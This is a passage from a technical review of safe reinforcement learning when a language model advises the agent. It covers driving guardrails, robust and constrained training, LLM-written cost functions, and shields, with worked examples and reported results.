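The researchers trained two other recovery policies, each with a language model that judged individual actions. The policy failed 16.2% of the time when the model's prompt included the correct action, and 55.6% of the time when the model had to determine whether an action was safe without that help. The difference is a fairly direct measurement of how much a real language model's errors increase collisions, though it does not separate random errors from persistent ones.

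ReGuard overestimated its ability to keep the car safe. It approved 99% of the actions from which it could do so, but flagged only 56% of the actions after which it failed. In the 20-step calculation, a check that catches 56% of unsafe actions leaves a 59% chance of an accident. That calculation applies only loosely to ReGuard, because the actions it missed may cluster in a few difficult situations.

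GPT-5 made the opposite error, rejecting 94% of the actions from which a safe recovery was still possible. Even so, it failed in most episodes because it did not identify the right direction to steer.

Pandya and colleagues also used one ReGuard guardrail to supervise three other language models, Llama models of different sizes, while they drove. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any of the other guardrails. A monitor based on LlamaGuard, an existing safety filter, had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which isn't an option for a moving car.

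In another test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by a language model, when the driver was about to do something unsafe. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver who ignored anything that didn't sound urgent. The researchers supplied the correct steering action in these tests, so the results show how well ReGuard timed and worded its warnings, not whether it could work out the right advice.

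ReGuard has no formal safety guarantee, unlike shields that block unsafe actions regardless of the adviser's suggestions. It also needs a simulator that reports failures accurately during training.

### Simple forecasts work nearly as well

The largest reduction in collisions came from giving the driver a forecast before it chose an action. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, used Jev as the driver. Jev is a model that reads text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. For each possible action, a second, small language model predicted how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds. Ordinary code turned the predictions into warnings such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s", and Jev then chose an action. Neither model learned to drive by trial and error, so the study tests the safety check without reinforcement learning.

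At a simulated motorway merge, Jev collided in 26.0% of trials when given only a description of the scene and in 2.4% when given the forecasts. In traffic replayed from recordings of two Californian freeways, the rate fell from 48.2% to 2.8%. The forecasts also included another automated car's settings, which the plain description of the merge left out, so part of the improvement there may come from the extra information.

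The researchers then replaced the predicting model with the assumption that every other vehicle keeps its speed and direction. The collision rates were 2.8% at the merge and 1.8% in replayed traffic, too close to the other results to distinguish from them. A useful check therefore doesn't have to be a language model. A calculation from positions and speeds is also unaffected by a language model's misunderstanding of the scene.

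Qu and colleagues give the error rates that SARAD lacks:

| Forecast | Dangerous actions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, simulated traffic | 5% | 3% |
| Constant speed, simulated traffic | 11% | 6% |
| Language model, replayed traffic | 7% | 10% |
| Constant speed, replayed traffic | 8% | 17% |

The false alarms delayed or prevented stops when stopping was the safer action, an effect that the collision rates do not measure. When a passenger asked the car to stop at the merge, the constant-speed forecast did not account for the driver behind braking. It warned of a rear-end collision in 36% of decisions, compared with 9% for the language model, and the car stopped in only 90 of 100 trials instead of all 100. On a roundabout, the same mistake increased the average stopping time from 2.2 to 8.3 seconds.

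With the language model's forecasts, 12 collisions remained at the merge. Eight involved a car trapped near the end of the ramp. The forecast had marked every option as dangerous for several steps, but it looked only two seconds ahead, and by then no safe action was left. Only one of the 12 happened because Jev chose an option it had been told to avoid.

### The missing experiment on noise

None of these driving studies varied an adviser's sampling noise while holding everything else constant. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026), language models controlled both cars at a merge, always at temperature 1. The researchers warn that a different temperature could change the collision rate and leave that test to future work.

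*ICR-Drive* (2026) adds noise to the instructions that driving models receive. The effect varied widely by model. One model's driving score fell by 15.2 points, and its infraction score, where lower means more violations, fell by 0.094. Another model, BEVDriver, lost only 2.0 points on its driving score, and its infraction score rose slightly. The experiment adds noise to a passenger's instructions to the driver, so it doesn't test noise in the advice an agent learns from.

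Xue and colleagues, whose rule limits when a teacher can take over, also found that their agents had lower safety costs during training than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, even with the weak teacher. A poor teacher therefore does not necessarily make training more dangerous. However, the teachers differed in skill, not in how consistently they repeated an answer.

A direct test would compare two advisers with the same average error rate, one making random errors and the other persistent errors, and count collisions per kilometre over many seeds. Simulators make this practical without risking injury.

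### What the simulators leave out

Most of these systems read exact positions and speeds from the simulator. A real car has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors, and misread images caused most of the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in current models. A safety check that used the same faulty estimates would probably miss the same dangers that the adviser missed.

Some simulators pause until the language model answers. In the merge study, GPT-6 Luna had the lowest collision rate, 0.6%, when it used the forecasts, but it took 2.2 seconds per decision. A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 55 metres in that time. Jev and its forecast took about 0.25 seconds, during which the car would travel roughly 6 metres.

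The other drivers are simplified too. In the replayed recordings, cars could brake for the automated car but not change lanes to avoid it. On the Virginia team's highway, traffic passed a slow car without causing it much trouble, so the simulation rewarded timid driving more than a busy road might.

Agents can also learn the particular roads they train on instead of learning to drive on any road. DriveVLM-RL completed 57% of its test trips in the CARLA town where it had trained, but an average of 5.8% in four other towns. An agent trained with a hand-written reward for smooth driving completed 40% in the first town and 14.3% in the others.

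## Training methods that allow for bad advice

The safety checks in the driving studies run after an adviser has answered. Designers can also change the agent's objective so that its policy accounts for possible errors in the advice. Researchers developed most of these methods without language models in mind, so the methods' value here depends on whether a language-model adviser fits their assumptions.

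### Preparing for the worst action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models an agent that does not fully control its own actions. With probability 1 − α the agent carries out the action it chose, and with probability α an adversary picks the action that most reduces long-run return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return under those conditions.

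This method uses the mixture from the ledge calculations, with α as the advice weight, but replaces the real adviser with the worst possible one. If α equals the actual advice weight, the expected return in the model is a lower limit on the agent's expected return with any adviser. The method suits systems in which the language model still chooses some actions after training.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give an equation for the value of a state under the best policy:

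V(s) = (1 − α) · max Q(s, a) + α · min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions. Suppose reaching the far end of the ledge is worth 1, a fall is worth 0, and the adversary acts on one step in a hundred. On the last step, the best action is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, so V is 0.99. Each earlier step multiplies this by 0.99, so the whole 20-step crossing is worth 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. If a longer path away from the edge is worth 0.85 because it takes more time, the robust agent takes it. An agent that expected no interference would value the ledge at 1 and walk along it.

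Now suppose the interference is random, so that only half of those steps lead outward. The ledge is then worth 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90, which is more than the longer path. The robust agent has given up 0.05 of return to guard against an adversary that doesn't exist, but it has also avoided a 10% chance of a fall. Whether that is overcautious depends on whether the reward reflects how bad a fall is.

Worst-case training helps only if the agent has a safer option. If a robot's only path runs along a ledge, the best policy is to follow that path whether or not training includes an adversary, so the robot falls just as often.

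Choosing α is also difficult. The limit has to hold in every state, so an average error rate is not enough when the adviser keeps making the same errors. For example, if an adviser decides half of the steps and is wrong 10% of the time, bad advice determines 5% of actions on average, which suggests α = 0.05. But if the adviser is always wrong at step 12, bad advice determines half of the actions there, and the guarantee for α = 0.05 no longer applies. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could vary by state, which would help if the designers knew where the adviser was unreliable.

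### Results with random and repeated errors

Tessler and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for the agent and one for the adversary, on simulated robots. They chose their settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Values of α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best there, and they used α = 0.1 on the other tasks. In testing, they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones and changed the robots' mass.

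In most tasks, the robust agents earned more reward than ordinary ones, even when nothing interfered with their actions. Preparing for the worst therefore reduced their reward less than the ledge example suggests. This may be partly because the adversary made the agent explore. On Hopper, robust agents with no other source of exploration still beat the ordinary agents.

The exception was Inverted Pendulum, where the robust agents did worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for Hopper may not have suited this task, or that a strong adversary makes it impossible to learn to balance the pole.

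The method could make training more dangerous, because the agent carries out the adversary's actions. Tessler and colleagues tried collecting experience without the adversary while still optimising for the worst case, and most of the benefit disappeared. An agent that needs to practise with harmful actions should do so in a simulator.

Liu and colleagues showed that preparing for an adversary need not require much more experience. Their algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of the return from each action. The agent takes the action with the best high estimate, and the simulated adversary takes the one with the worst low estimate. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the algorithm comes within ε of the best robust return after a number of episodes proportional to

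SAH³ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, when ε is small. No algorithm can do fundamentally better even without an adversary. The result applies to tasks with a limited number of states, such as grid worlds.

They trained agents with α = 0.2 on Cliff Walking and an inverted pendulum, then tested them with two kinds of interference. One replaced some actions with random ones. The other always substituted the same bad action, which in Cliff Walking was a step towards the cliff. These roughly correspond to sampling noise and persistent error, although both kinds of interference came at random moments. Overall, the robust agents received much more reward than agents trained without an adversary. In Cliff Walking the reward is −100 for a fall and −1 for an ordinary step, so a large gain there probably means fewer falls.

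Both teams' guarantees apply to the final policy's return and do not limit accidents during training. Tessler and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic when it is used with neural networks. Neither team tested a language-model adviser.

### A price on harm

A worst-case agent avoids falls only as far as falls reduce its reward. A constrained agent also has a budget for harm, enforced by the price λ on cost, which mathematicians call a *Lagrange multiplier*. Kushwaha and colleagues give the rule for adjusting the price, which in practice never goes below zero:

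λ ← λ + η × (average cost − budget)

The step size η determines how quickly the price changes.

Suppose a skilled robot falls on 2% of crossings if it walks and 12% if it runs, and running earns an extra 0.5 reward per crossing. Running adds an average of 0.10 falls per crossing, so it is worthwhile only while λ, the penalty per fall, is below 5. Suppose also that the budget is 0.05 falls per crossing. If the robot always runs, it exceeds the budget and λ rises. Once λ passes 5, the robot walks, its fall rate drops below the budget and λ decreases again. In the long run, the robot runs on 30% of crossings, because 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.05.

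The robot therefore falls on 5% of crossings, the most the constraint allows. It could fall on only 2%, but allowing the extra falls earns it more reward.

Falls caused by bad advice also count toward the constraint, so they raise the penalty for falling. But a higher penalty can change only what the agent controls. If the adviser with a hazard of 0.10 decides half of the steps on the ledge, the robot will fall on at least 64% of crossings, however careful its own policy is. The penalty then rises without limit and eventually outweighs the reward. A constraint works here only if the training method can also reduce the weight given to advice.

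When the budget is achievable and the optimisation succeeds, the final policy meets it on average. The policy may still exceed the budget during training, as most of the constrained methods in CRAX did.

### When the cost signal is wrong

A budget also depends on the system noticing violations. Suppose a language model decides whether a fall has occurred and misses 30% of falls at random. The measured cost is then 0.7 times the true one, so a budget of 0.05 permits a true fall rate of

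0.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.071

The robot in the example would run on 51% of crossings instead of 30%, and its measured cost would still be exactly on budget. If the designers know the miss rate, they can fix this by lowering the budget for measured cost to 0.035.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the model also reports a fall on 3% of safe crossings, a measured budget of 0.05 permits a true rate of only about 0.03. If that share exceeds 5%, even a robot that never falls would exceed the budget, and the penalty would rise indefinitely.

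Persistent misses are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the model detects every fall except those in one dark stretch of the ledge. Running there adds nothing to the measured cost, so the robot can learn to run there every time. The constraint still limits falls elsewhere to 0.05, but it does not limit falls in the dark stretch. Neither lowering the budget nor asking the model several times about each crossing would help.

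### Cost functions written by a language model

One way to manage this risk is to bias the errors towards caution and then check them against data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with PROCO, a method for *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data without acting in the environment.

Such data often contain few accidents, because a human operator stops the robot just before a collision. The last recorded state then looks safe even though a crash was already unavoidable. An agent trained without examples of the crash gets no signal to avoid that state.

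PROCO prompts a language model to write a short program that labels each state safe or unsafe. The prompt describes the measurements and the safety rule, and includes an instruction to be a little more conservative than the rule. The program must flag every one of 100 recorded unsafe states and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

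In one task, a robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program used that distance and flagged only 2% of safe states as unsafe. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres. The extra 0.15 metres is a persistent error that the designers chose deliberately, because a false alarm reduces reward somewhat but a missed violation could cause an accident.

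The test on unsafe states can also expose mistakes in the description. A walking robot had a speed limit of 2.34, and the first program flagged anything within 5% of it. It still missed two of the 100 unsafe states, because the data recorded the speed at the end of each step and the robot had been faster partway through. Asking the language model again without showing it the result would probably not have revealed this. Widening the margin to 15% fixed the problem.

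However, a program can pass the test and still make mistakes. One that misses 1% of violations at random would pass a single test on 100 examples about 37% of the time. The test also cannot show whether a program misses kinds of violation absent from the examples.

PROCO next trains several models of how the environment responds to actions. These models simulate one step from the recorded states, with some random variation in the actions, and the program labels the results. An existing offline algorithm then uses the simulated violations to learn which states lead to violations.

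### What the caution costs

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, with three seeds each. They removed all unsafe examples from the training data. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the data, and a task counts as safe if the average cost is at most 1.

| Algorithm | Average cost | Safe tasks | Average reward |
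|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 4.96 → 0.69 | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 6.99 → 1.44 | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

This is the clearest evidence that a language model's guidance can improve safety, because the researchers measured violations directly and found large reductions. But the agents also achieved much less. On five of the 15 tasks that FISOR completed safely with PROCO, FISOR's reward was 0.03 or lower, so it may have stayed safe mainly by doing very little. The results were better for two running robots, which kept about half of their reward and had no violations.

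PROCO also had the safety rule and the 100 unsafe examples, which the original algorithms lacked. But extra data alone did not close the gap. When both versions of FISOR could train on 10% of the unsafe data, the average cost was about 7 without PROCO and 0.75 with it.

With FISOR, checking the program reduced the average cost from 1.45 without feedback to 0.90 with up to five rounds of feedback and 0.60 with up to ten. Leaving out the request to be conservative raised the average cost to 1.51. The simulation had to be short because errors in the learned models build up. Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average cost to 4.41.

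Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO to an algorithm never changes its classification of a recorded state from dangerous to safe. This guarantee is relative to the original algorithm and does not limit the number of accidents after training. No accidents happen during training, because the agent learns only from recordings and simulations. The measurements must include whatever the safety rule refers to, and the method does not yet work with images.

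### Rare disasters

A limit on average damage treats a hundred scratches the same as one crash that does a hundred times the damage of a scratch. Suppose one robot does 2 units of damage on every crossing, while another does none on 99 crossings and 100 units on the hundredth. The second robot averages only 1 unit per crossing, so a method that minimises average damage would select it.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The first robot's CVaR is still 2. The second robot's worst five crossings in a hundred are the crash and four with no damage, so its CVaR is 100/5 = 20. Kushwaha and colleagues list CVaR and variance among the risk measures that researchers build into an agent's objective.

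CVaR can reveal persistent errors that an average hides. In the earlier ledge example, the robot fell on 54% of crossings with an adviser that was unreliable on only half of the ledges, and on 71% with an adviser whose errors were spread evenly. The first adviser is safer on average. But on the worst half of the ledges, the robot falls 90% of the time with the first adviser and 71% with the second, so the second is safer by CVaR across ledges.

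This works only if the designers measure each ledge separately. For a single crossing, the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If the chance of a fall is 2%, the worst 5% of crossings are the 2% with a fall and another 3% without one, so their average cost, the CVaR, is 0.4. If the chance is 5% or more, the CVaR is 1. Measured this way, CVaR depends only on the overall chance of a fall, not on how the errors cluster.

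Penalising variance instead could discourage useful advice. The beginner on the ledge got further with an adviser, but its returns became more variable, so a large enough penalty would favour leaving the adviser out. CVaR would not, because on the worst 20% of crossings the beginner averaged 0.25 steps with advice and none without it.

However, CVaR discards most of the data. At the 5% level, it uses only the worst five of 100 crossings. A disaster that happens once in a thousand crossings has a 90% chance of not appearing in those 100, in which case CVaR is as misleading as the average. Minimising CVaR also does not guarantee safety during training, when the agent is still learning what its worst outcomes are.

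### Starting from a safe policy

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), gives the strongest guarantee during training. It starts with a cautious policy, called a *prior*, and returns to it when necessary. The experiments used priors trained in a simulator or on recorded data.

The agent learns a model of the environment from its own experience. Before each action, it uses this model to estimate how much cost would follow if it took the action and then let the prior finish the episode. It goes ahead only if

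cost so far + estimated future cost < budget

and otherwise the prior takes over. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has already used 2. An action with an estimated future cost of 2 is acceptable, because the total is 4, but one with an estimated cost of 3.5 is not.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain, so the prior takes over often at first and less often as the agent gains experience. When the agent practises in its model, each attempt ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent receives only the reward the prior is expected to earn from there. This encourages the agent to find better routes on which the prior doesn't need to take over.

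Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. They also prove that the agent's performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proofs assume that the environment responds smoothly to small changes in the agent's actions and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The prior must also meet the budget in every environment consistent with what the designers initially know. Like the constraints above, the cost guarantee applies to the average, so a single episode can still exceed the budget.

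SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison, with five seeds each. No other method that stayed within budget earned noticeably more reward. On a real remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and stayed within budget in all five runs.

Wendl and colleagues also added random errors to the agent's actions, of up to an eighth of the full action range. The agents stayed within budget and performed about as well as before. Like sampling noise, these errors averaged zero and changed at every step. The researchers did not test an error that always pushed in the same direction.

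### Could a language model be the safe policy?

A language model would be a poor choice for the prior, which takes over in awkward situations and so needs to be most reliable then. Even GPT-5 produced some dangerous plans in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and it failed in most episodes when it steered Pandya and colleagues' simulated car.

SOOPER's rule also offers no protection from a bad prior. If the model of the environment correctly predicts that the prior will cause an accident, the estimated future cost is high for every action, so the rule gives control to the prior, and does so sooner the more dangerous the prior is.

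Speed is another obstacle. The car in the experiment received a command every 17 milliseconds, while the fastest language-model driver in the merge study needed about 250 milliseconds. Designers could train a small network to copy the language model and use the copy as the prior, but the copy would also have any persistent errors of the original.

They could at least test such a prior first. If it completed 59 crossings without a fall, they could be 95% confident that its fall rate was below 5%. But the test would cover only crossings from the usual starting point, and the prior has to work in any situation the agent gets into.

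A language model might do better as the source of the riskier proposals. The safety theorem sets no conditions on the policy that suggests actions, because the rule checks each action before the agent takes it. The language model could therefore make random or persistent errors without breaking the guarantee, provided that the prior came from a safer source and the model of the environment was reliable. Wendl and colleagues did not try this, but an experiment could compare the two kinds of error by counting how often the prior has to take over.

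## Shields: blocking unsafe actions whatever the adviser says

Like SOOPER, a *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it. Before training, software uses the designers' model of the environment to calculate the risk of each action in each state. During and after training, the shield allows only actions with acceptable risk. Unlike the learned collision predictors in the driving studies, a shield provides a provable limit on risk, as long as the model is correct.

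### Building a shield

The model lists the states, the actions and the probability of each outcome. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest omitting the temperature and the destination, which makes the model much smaller.

Designers write the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "F fallen" means that the robot falls at some point, and "G not fallen" means that it never does. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe Tempest, a tool that takes such a rule and calculates the risk of every action a in every state s:

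risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. V(s′) is the risk of the safest action in s′. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the task has ended safely. The risk of an action is therefore the chance of an accident if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible.

The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, Tempest's shield allows only the least risky one.

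### A three-step ledge by hand

Suppose the ledge is three steps long and slippery. A careful step ends in a fall 1% of the time, a quick step 5% of the time, and a step outward every time.

The calculation works backwards from the last step. With one step left, a careful step has a risk of 1% and a quick one has a risk of 5%, so the lowest achievable risk is 1%. With two steps left, a careful step has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99%, and a quick one has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%. Repeating this once more completes the table.

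| Steps left | Careful step | Quick step | Outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.97% | 6.89% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 5.95% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 5.00% | 100% |

With a threshold of 6%, the shield blocks "outward" everywhere and blocks a quick step at the start. It allows quick steps after that.

A stricter kind of shield ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent. The software marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The shield keeps the agent out of every marked state. This would rule out every position on this ledge, because the agent can slip even when it steps carefully. Könighofer and colleagues point out that in such cases designers have to relax the safety requirement.

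### Why the guarantee doesn't depend on the adviser

Whatever the adviser suggests, the robot can only take a careful first step and then at most two quick ones, so it falls on at most 10.7% of crossings.

The next table assumes that the adviser decides every step and that the shield replaces a blocked action with a careful step.

| Adviser's answers | Falls without the shield | Falls with the shield |
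|---|---|---|
| Always "careful" | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| "Careful" or "quick" at random | 8.7% | 6.9% |
| Always "quick" | 14.3% | 10.7% |
| Any of the three at random | 73.0% | 5.6% |
| Always "outward" | 100% | 3.0% |

The limit applies to both sampling noise and persistent error. The worst adviser becomes as safe as the best one because the shield replaces everything it suggests. The mildly reckless adviser does more damage because most of its suggestions pass the shield. Advice still affects the risk, but the risk stays between 3.0% and 10.7%.

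This works only if the shield comes after the last choice and before the action. The shield also needs the correct state. If the robot has three steps left and a faulty sensor reports two, the shield will approve a quick step that it should block. A language model that described the state to the shield could cause the same mistake, and the guarantee would then depend on the language model.

### Filtering before the choice or replacing afterwards

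A *pre-shield* removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

With a pre-shield, the agent still picks the action it rates highest among those allowed. The learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, which versions of PPO and DQN can do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can mislead the agent during learning. Suppose the robot chooses "outward", the shield substitutes a careful step, and the robot earns a reward of 1. If the algorithm credits that reward to "outward", the robot learns that stepping off the ledge earns a reward. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose, as does the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

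Replacing actions can slow exploration too, because the agent doesn't try the actions it chose. Könighofer and colleagues suggest substituting a similar action or the agent's second choice. They add that an algorithm that converges to a good policy without a shield still does so with one, if the shield's rules stay fixed.

The two methods can also differ in risk. Suppose the robot has two steps left, and the adviser gives "outward" a probability of 88%, "quick" 10% and "careful" 2%. Filtering removes "outward" and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion, which makes a quick step 83% likely, so the robot slips 4.3% of the time. Replacing "outward" with a careful step leaves a quick step only 10% likely, and the robot slips 1.4% of the time.

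### A limit per step is not a limit per crossing

Now suppose the robot can also stand still, at no risk. The lowest achievable risk becomes zero everywhere, because the robot could always stop. A careful step then has a risk of just 1%, however many steps remain, and a shield with a threshold of 1% approves it every time. On the full 20-step ledge, the robot falls on

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of crossings. Each approval is correct in isolation. The calculation assumes that the robot will be as safe as possible from the next step onwards, which here means stopping, and then it makes the same assumption again one step later.

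Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold low enough to keep the total below 5% would also block every careful step, and the robot would never move.

Könighofer and colleagues discuss a four-step task in which a risky action causes an accident 10% of the time and a safe action never does. If the limit for the whole task is 10%, the agent can take only one risky action. A shield that applies the 10% limit to each step separately allows four, which gives a 34% chance of an accident. They still prefer checking each step, because shields that count past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. Tempest's threshold also applies to each action separately, so setting it to 0.01 does not limit accidents to one episode in a hundred.

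### What a shield cannot know

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) design shields that do limit the risk of a whole episode. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning.) Such a shield generally needs a memory. On the three-step ledge without the option of stopping, a 7% limit allows one quick step, which brings the total risk to 6.9%, but not two, which bring it to 10.7%, so the shield has to record whether the robot has already taken one.

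Even a shield with memory cannot always enforce a limit on the robot's chance of dying. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss sends the robot to one of two ledges, each with a safe path and a fatal path. A robot that would take the fatal path on only one ledge is within the limit, but one that would take it on both always dies. When a robot on the left ledge heads for the fatal path, the shield has no way to determine what that robot would have done on the right.

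Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

One response is an "optimistic" shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it didn't take. This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths. It always keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

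Heck and colleagues' compromise is a *saturated* shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. With the two ledges, such a shield might permit the fatal path on the left and forbid it on the right. They prove that saturated shields always exist and give a way to approach one during use. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it goes through the choices the agent proposed and permits each one only if the most dangerous policy it would then allow stays within the limit. The updates have to wait until the episode ends because updating at every step can break the safety guarantee.

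The order of the proposals matters because permitting an early one uses up some of the risk allowance, which a later, more useful one may need. An erratic adviser could not make this shield unsafe, but it could waste the allowance on pointless risks.

For a limit of 5%, the table gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The greedy agent trained without regard for safety, and the random agent chose every action with equal probability.

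| Task and agent | No shield | Per-step shield | Shield updated after each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 47.9% | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| Smaller drone map, greedy | 24.0% | 0.1% (21%) | 4.9% (25%) |
| Smaller drone map, random | 96.2% | 5.2% (84%) | 0.0% (72%) |
| Larger drone map, random | about 100% | 10.1% (76%) | 4.2% (76%) |
| Slippery corridor, random | 73.3% | 0.0% (12%) | 4.9% (13%) |

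In the power management task, the per-step shield blocked no actions, even with a limit of 1%, so it had no effect. The new shield kept the random agent, which is about as noisy as an adviser can be, within the limit on all three maps.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Heck and colleagues assume that the designers know every transition probability. Designers usually have to estimate them, and a simple estimate can be badly wrong. If they test the quick step 20 times, there is a 36% chance that the robot never slips. They would then estimate the chance of slipping as zero, and a shield built on that estimate would treat quick steps as harmless.

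*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability instead. One slip in 100 careful steps gives a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.03% to 5.4% for the chance of a slip. At the top of that range, even three careful steps would end in a fall about 15% of the time, so no shield could guarantee a limit of 7%. With 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the range narrows to about 0.8–1.2%. The worst case for three careful steps is then 3.6%, so a shield could guarantee the limit.

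Their shield also limits the risk of the whole episode, by giving the agent a *violation budget* that it spends as it goes. Suppose the budget is 7% and, for simplicity, the slip probabilities are exactly 1% and 5%. A quick first step uses 5% and leaves

(0.07 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

for the other two steps. Two careful steps need 1.99%, so they fit, but a second quick step does not.

If an action can lead to several states, the agent must assign a budget to each one in advance. The average of these budgets, calculated with the worst probabilities in the ranges, may not exceed the current budget. With the two ledges, the agent could assign 100% to the left and 0% to the right. These budgets give the shield the information that was missing from Heck and colleagues' example, so the two results don't conflict. A language model that only names an action doesn't assign budgets, so another part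 of the system would have to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic for this in their experiments.

They prove that the shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy that obeys it stays within the limit if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. The proof requires a finite set of safety-relevant states and a starting state from which the limit is achievable in the worst case. With 95% confidence in the ranges, there is up to a 5% chance that a true probability lies outside its range and the guarantee doesn't apply. This does not mean that 5% of episodes end in an accident.

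They also prove that the shield is nearly *optimal*, which means that obeying it costs little return compared with the best safe policy. If returns always lie between −B and B, the loss for the model with ranges is at most

2B · e / (e + p − β)

Here p is the limit, β is the calculated worst-case risk at the start under the safest behaviour, and e is the largest error in that calculation across states. With B = 1, e = 0.001 and a gap of 0.03 between p and β, the loss is at most 0.065. If the calculation is exact, the loss is zero. The result assumes that β is strictly below p and that, if designers merge states to simplify the model, each sequence of merged states and actions still corresponds to only one real sequence. For the true environment, the loss has extra terms, which shrink as the ranges narrow.

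The experiments used two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields built on single estimates often broke the limit with small or moderate numbers of samples. The robust shields kept to it, and their rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the data grew. The researchers could not build a robust shield for a slippery Pacman map when they had too few samples. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes, with three seeds. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of episodes would get through 15 without a violation about one time in five, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the test.

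Collecting the data could be dangerous too, because the method tries every action in every state, including those near the edge. The team used a simulator.

### The slippery cliff

Pranger and Könighofer tested Tempest's shields on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for slipping into lava. They trained PPO agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, repeating each setup five times.

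Both shields made the agent keep its distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into lava throughout training.

In a second test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent could move in the worst possible way. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid being caught and its reward stayed low. Shielding can therefore speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to discover the dangers for itself.

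Könighofer and colleagues found that allowing a little risk can also help. In their test, wind sometimes pushed a drone towards buildings, and the shield limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer collisions. But the agents with limits of 3% and 5% learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a 0% limit, which took a long detour.

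### Shields that learn their own risks

Some methods replace the model with a neural network that learns the risks from experience. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a *cost critic* that estimates the lowest achievable future cost after each action. If the agent's planned actions would exceed its cost budget on average, the shield mixes in the safest known action just often enough to prevent that. Suppose the agent has 5 units of budget left, its plan would cost 8 and the safest action would cost 2. Ignoring discounting, the agent takes the safest action half the time.

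The expected cost is then at most

budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

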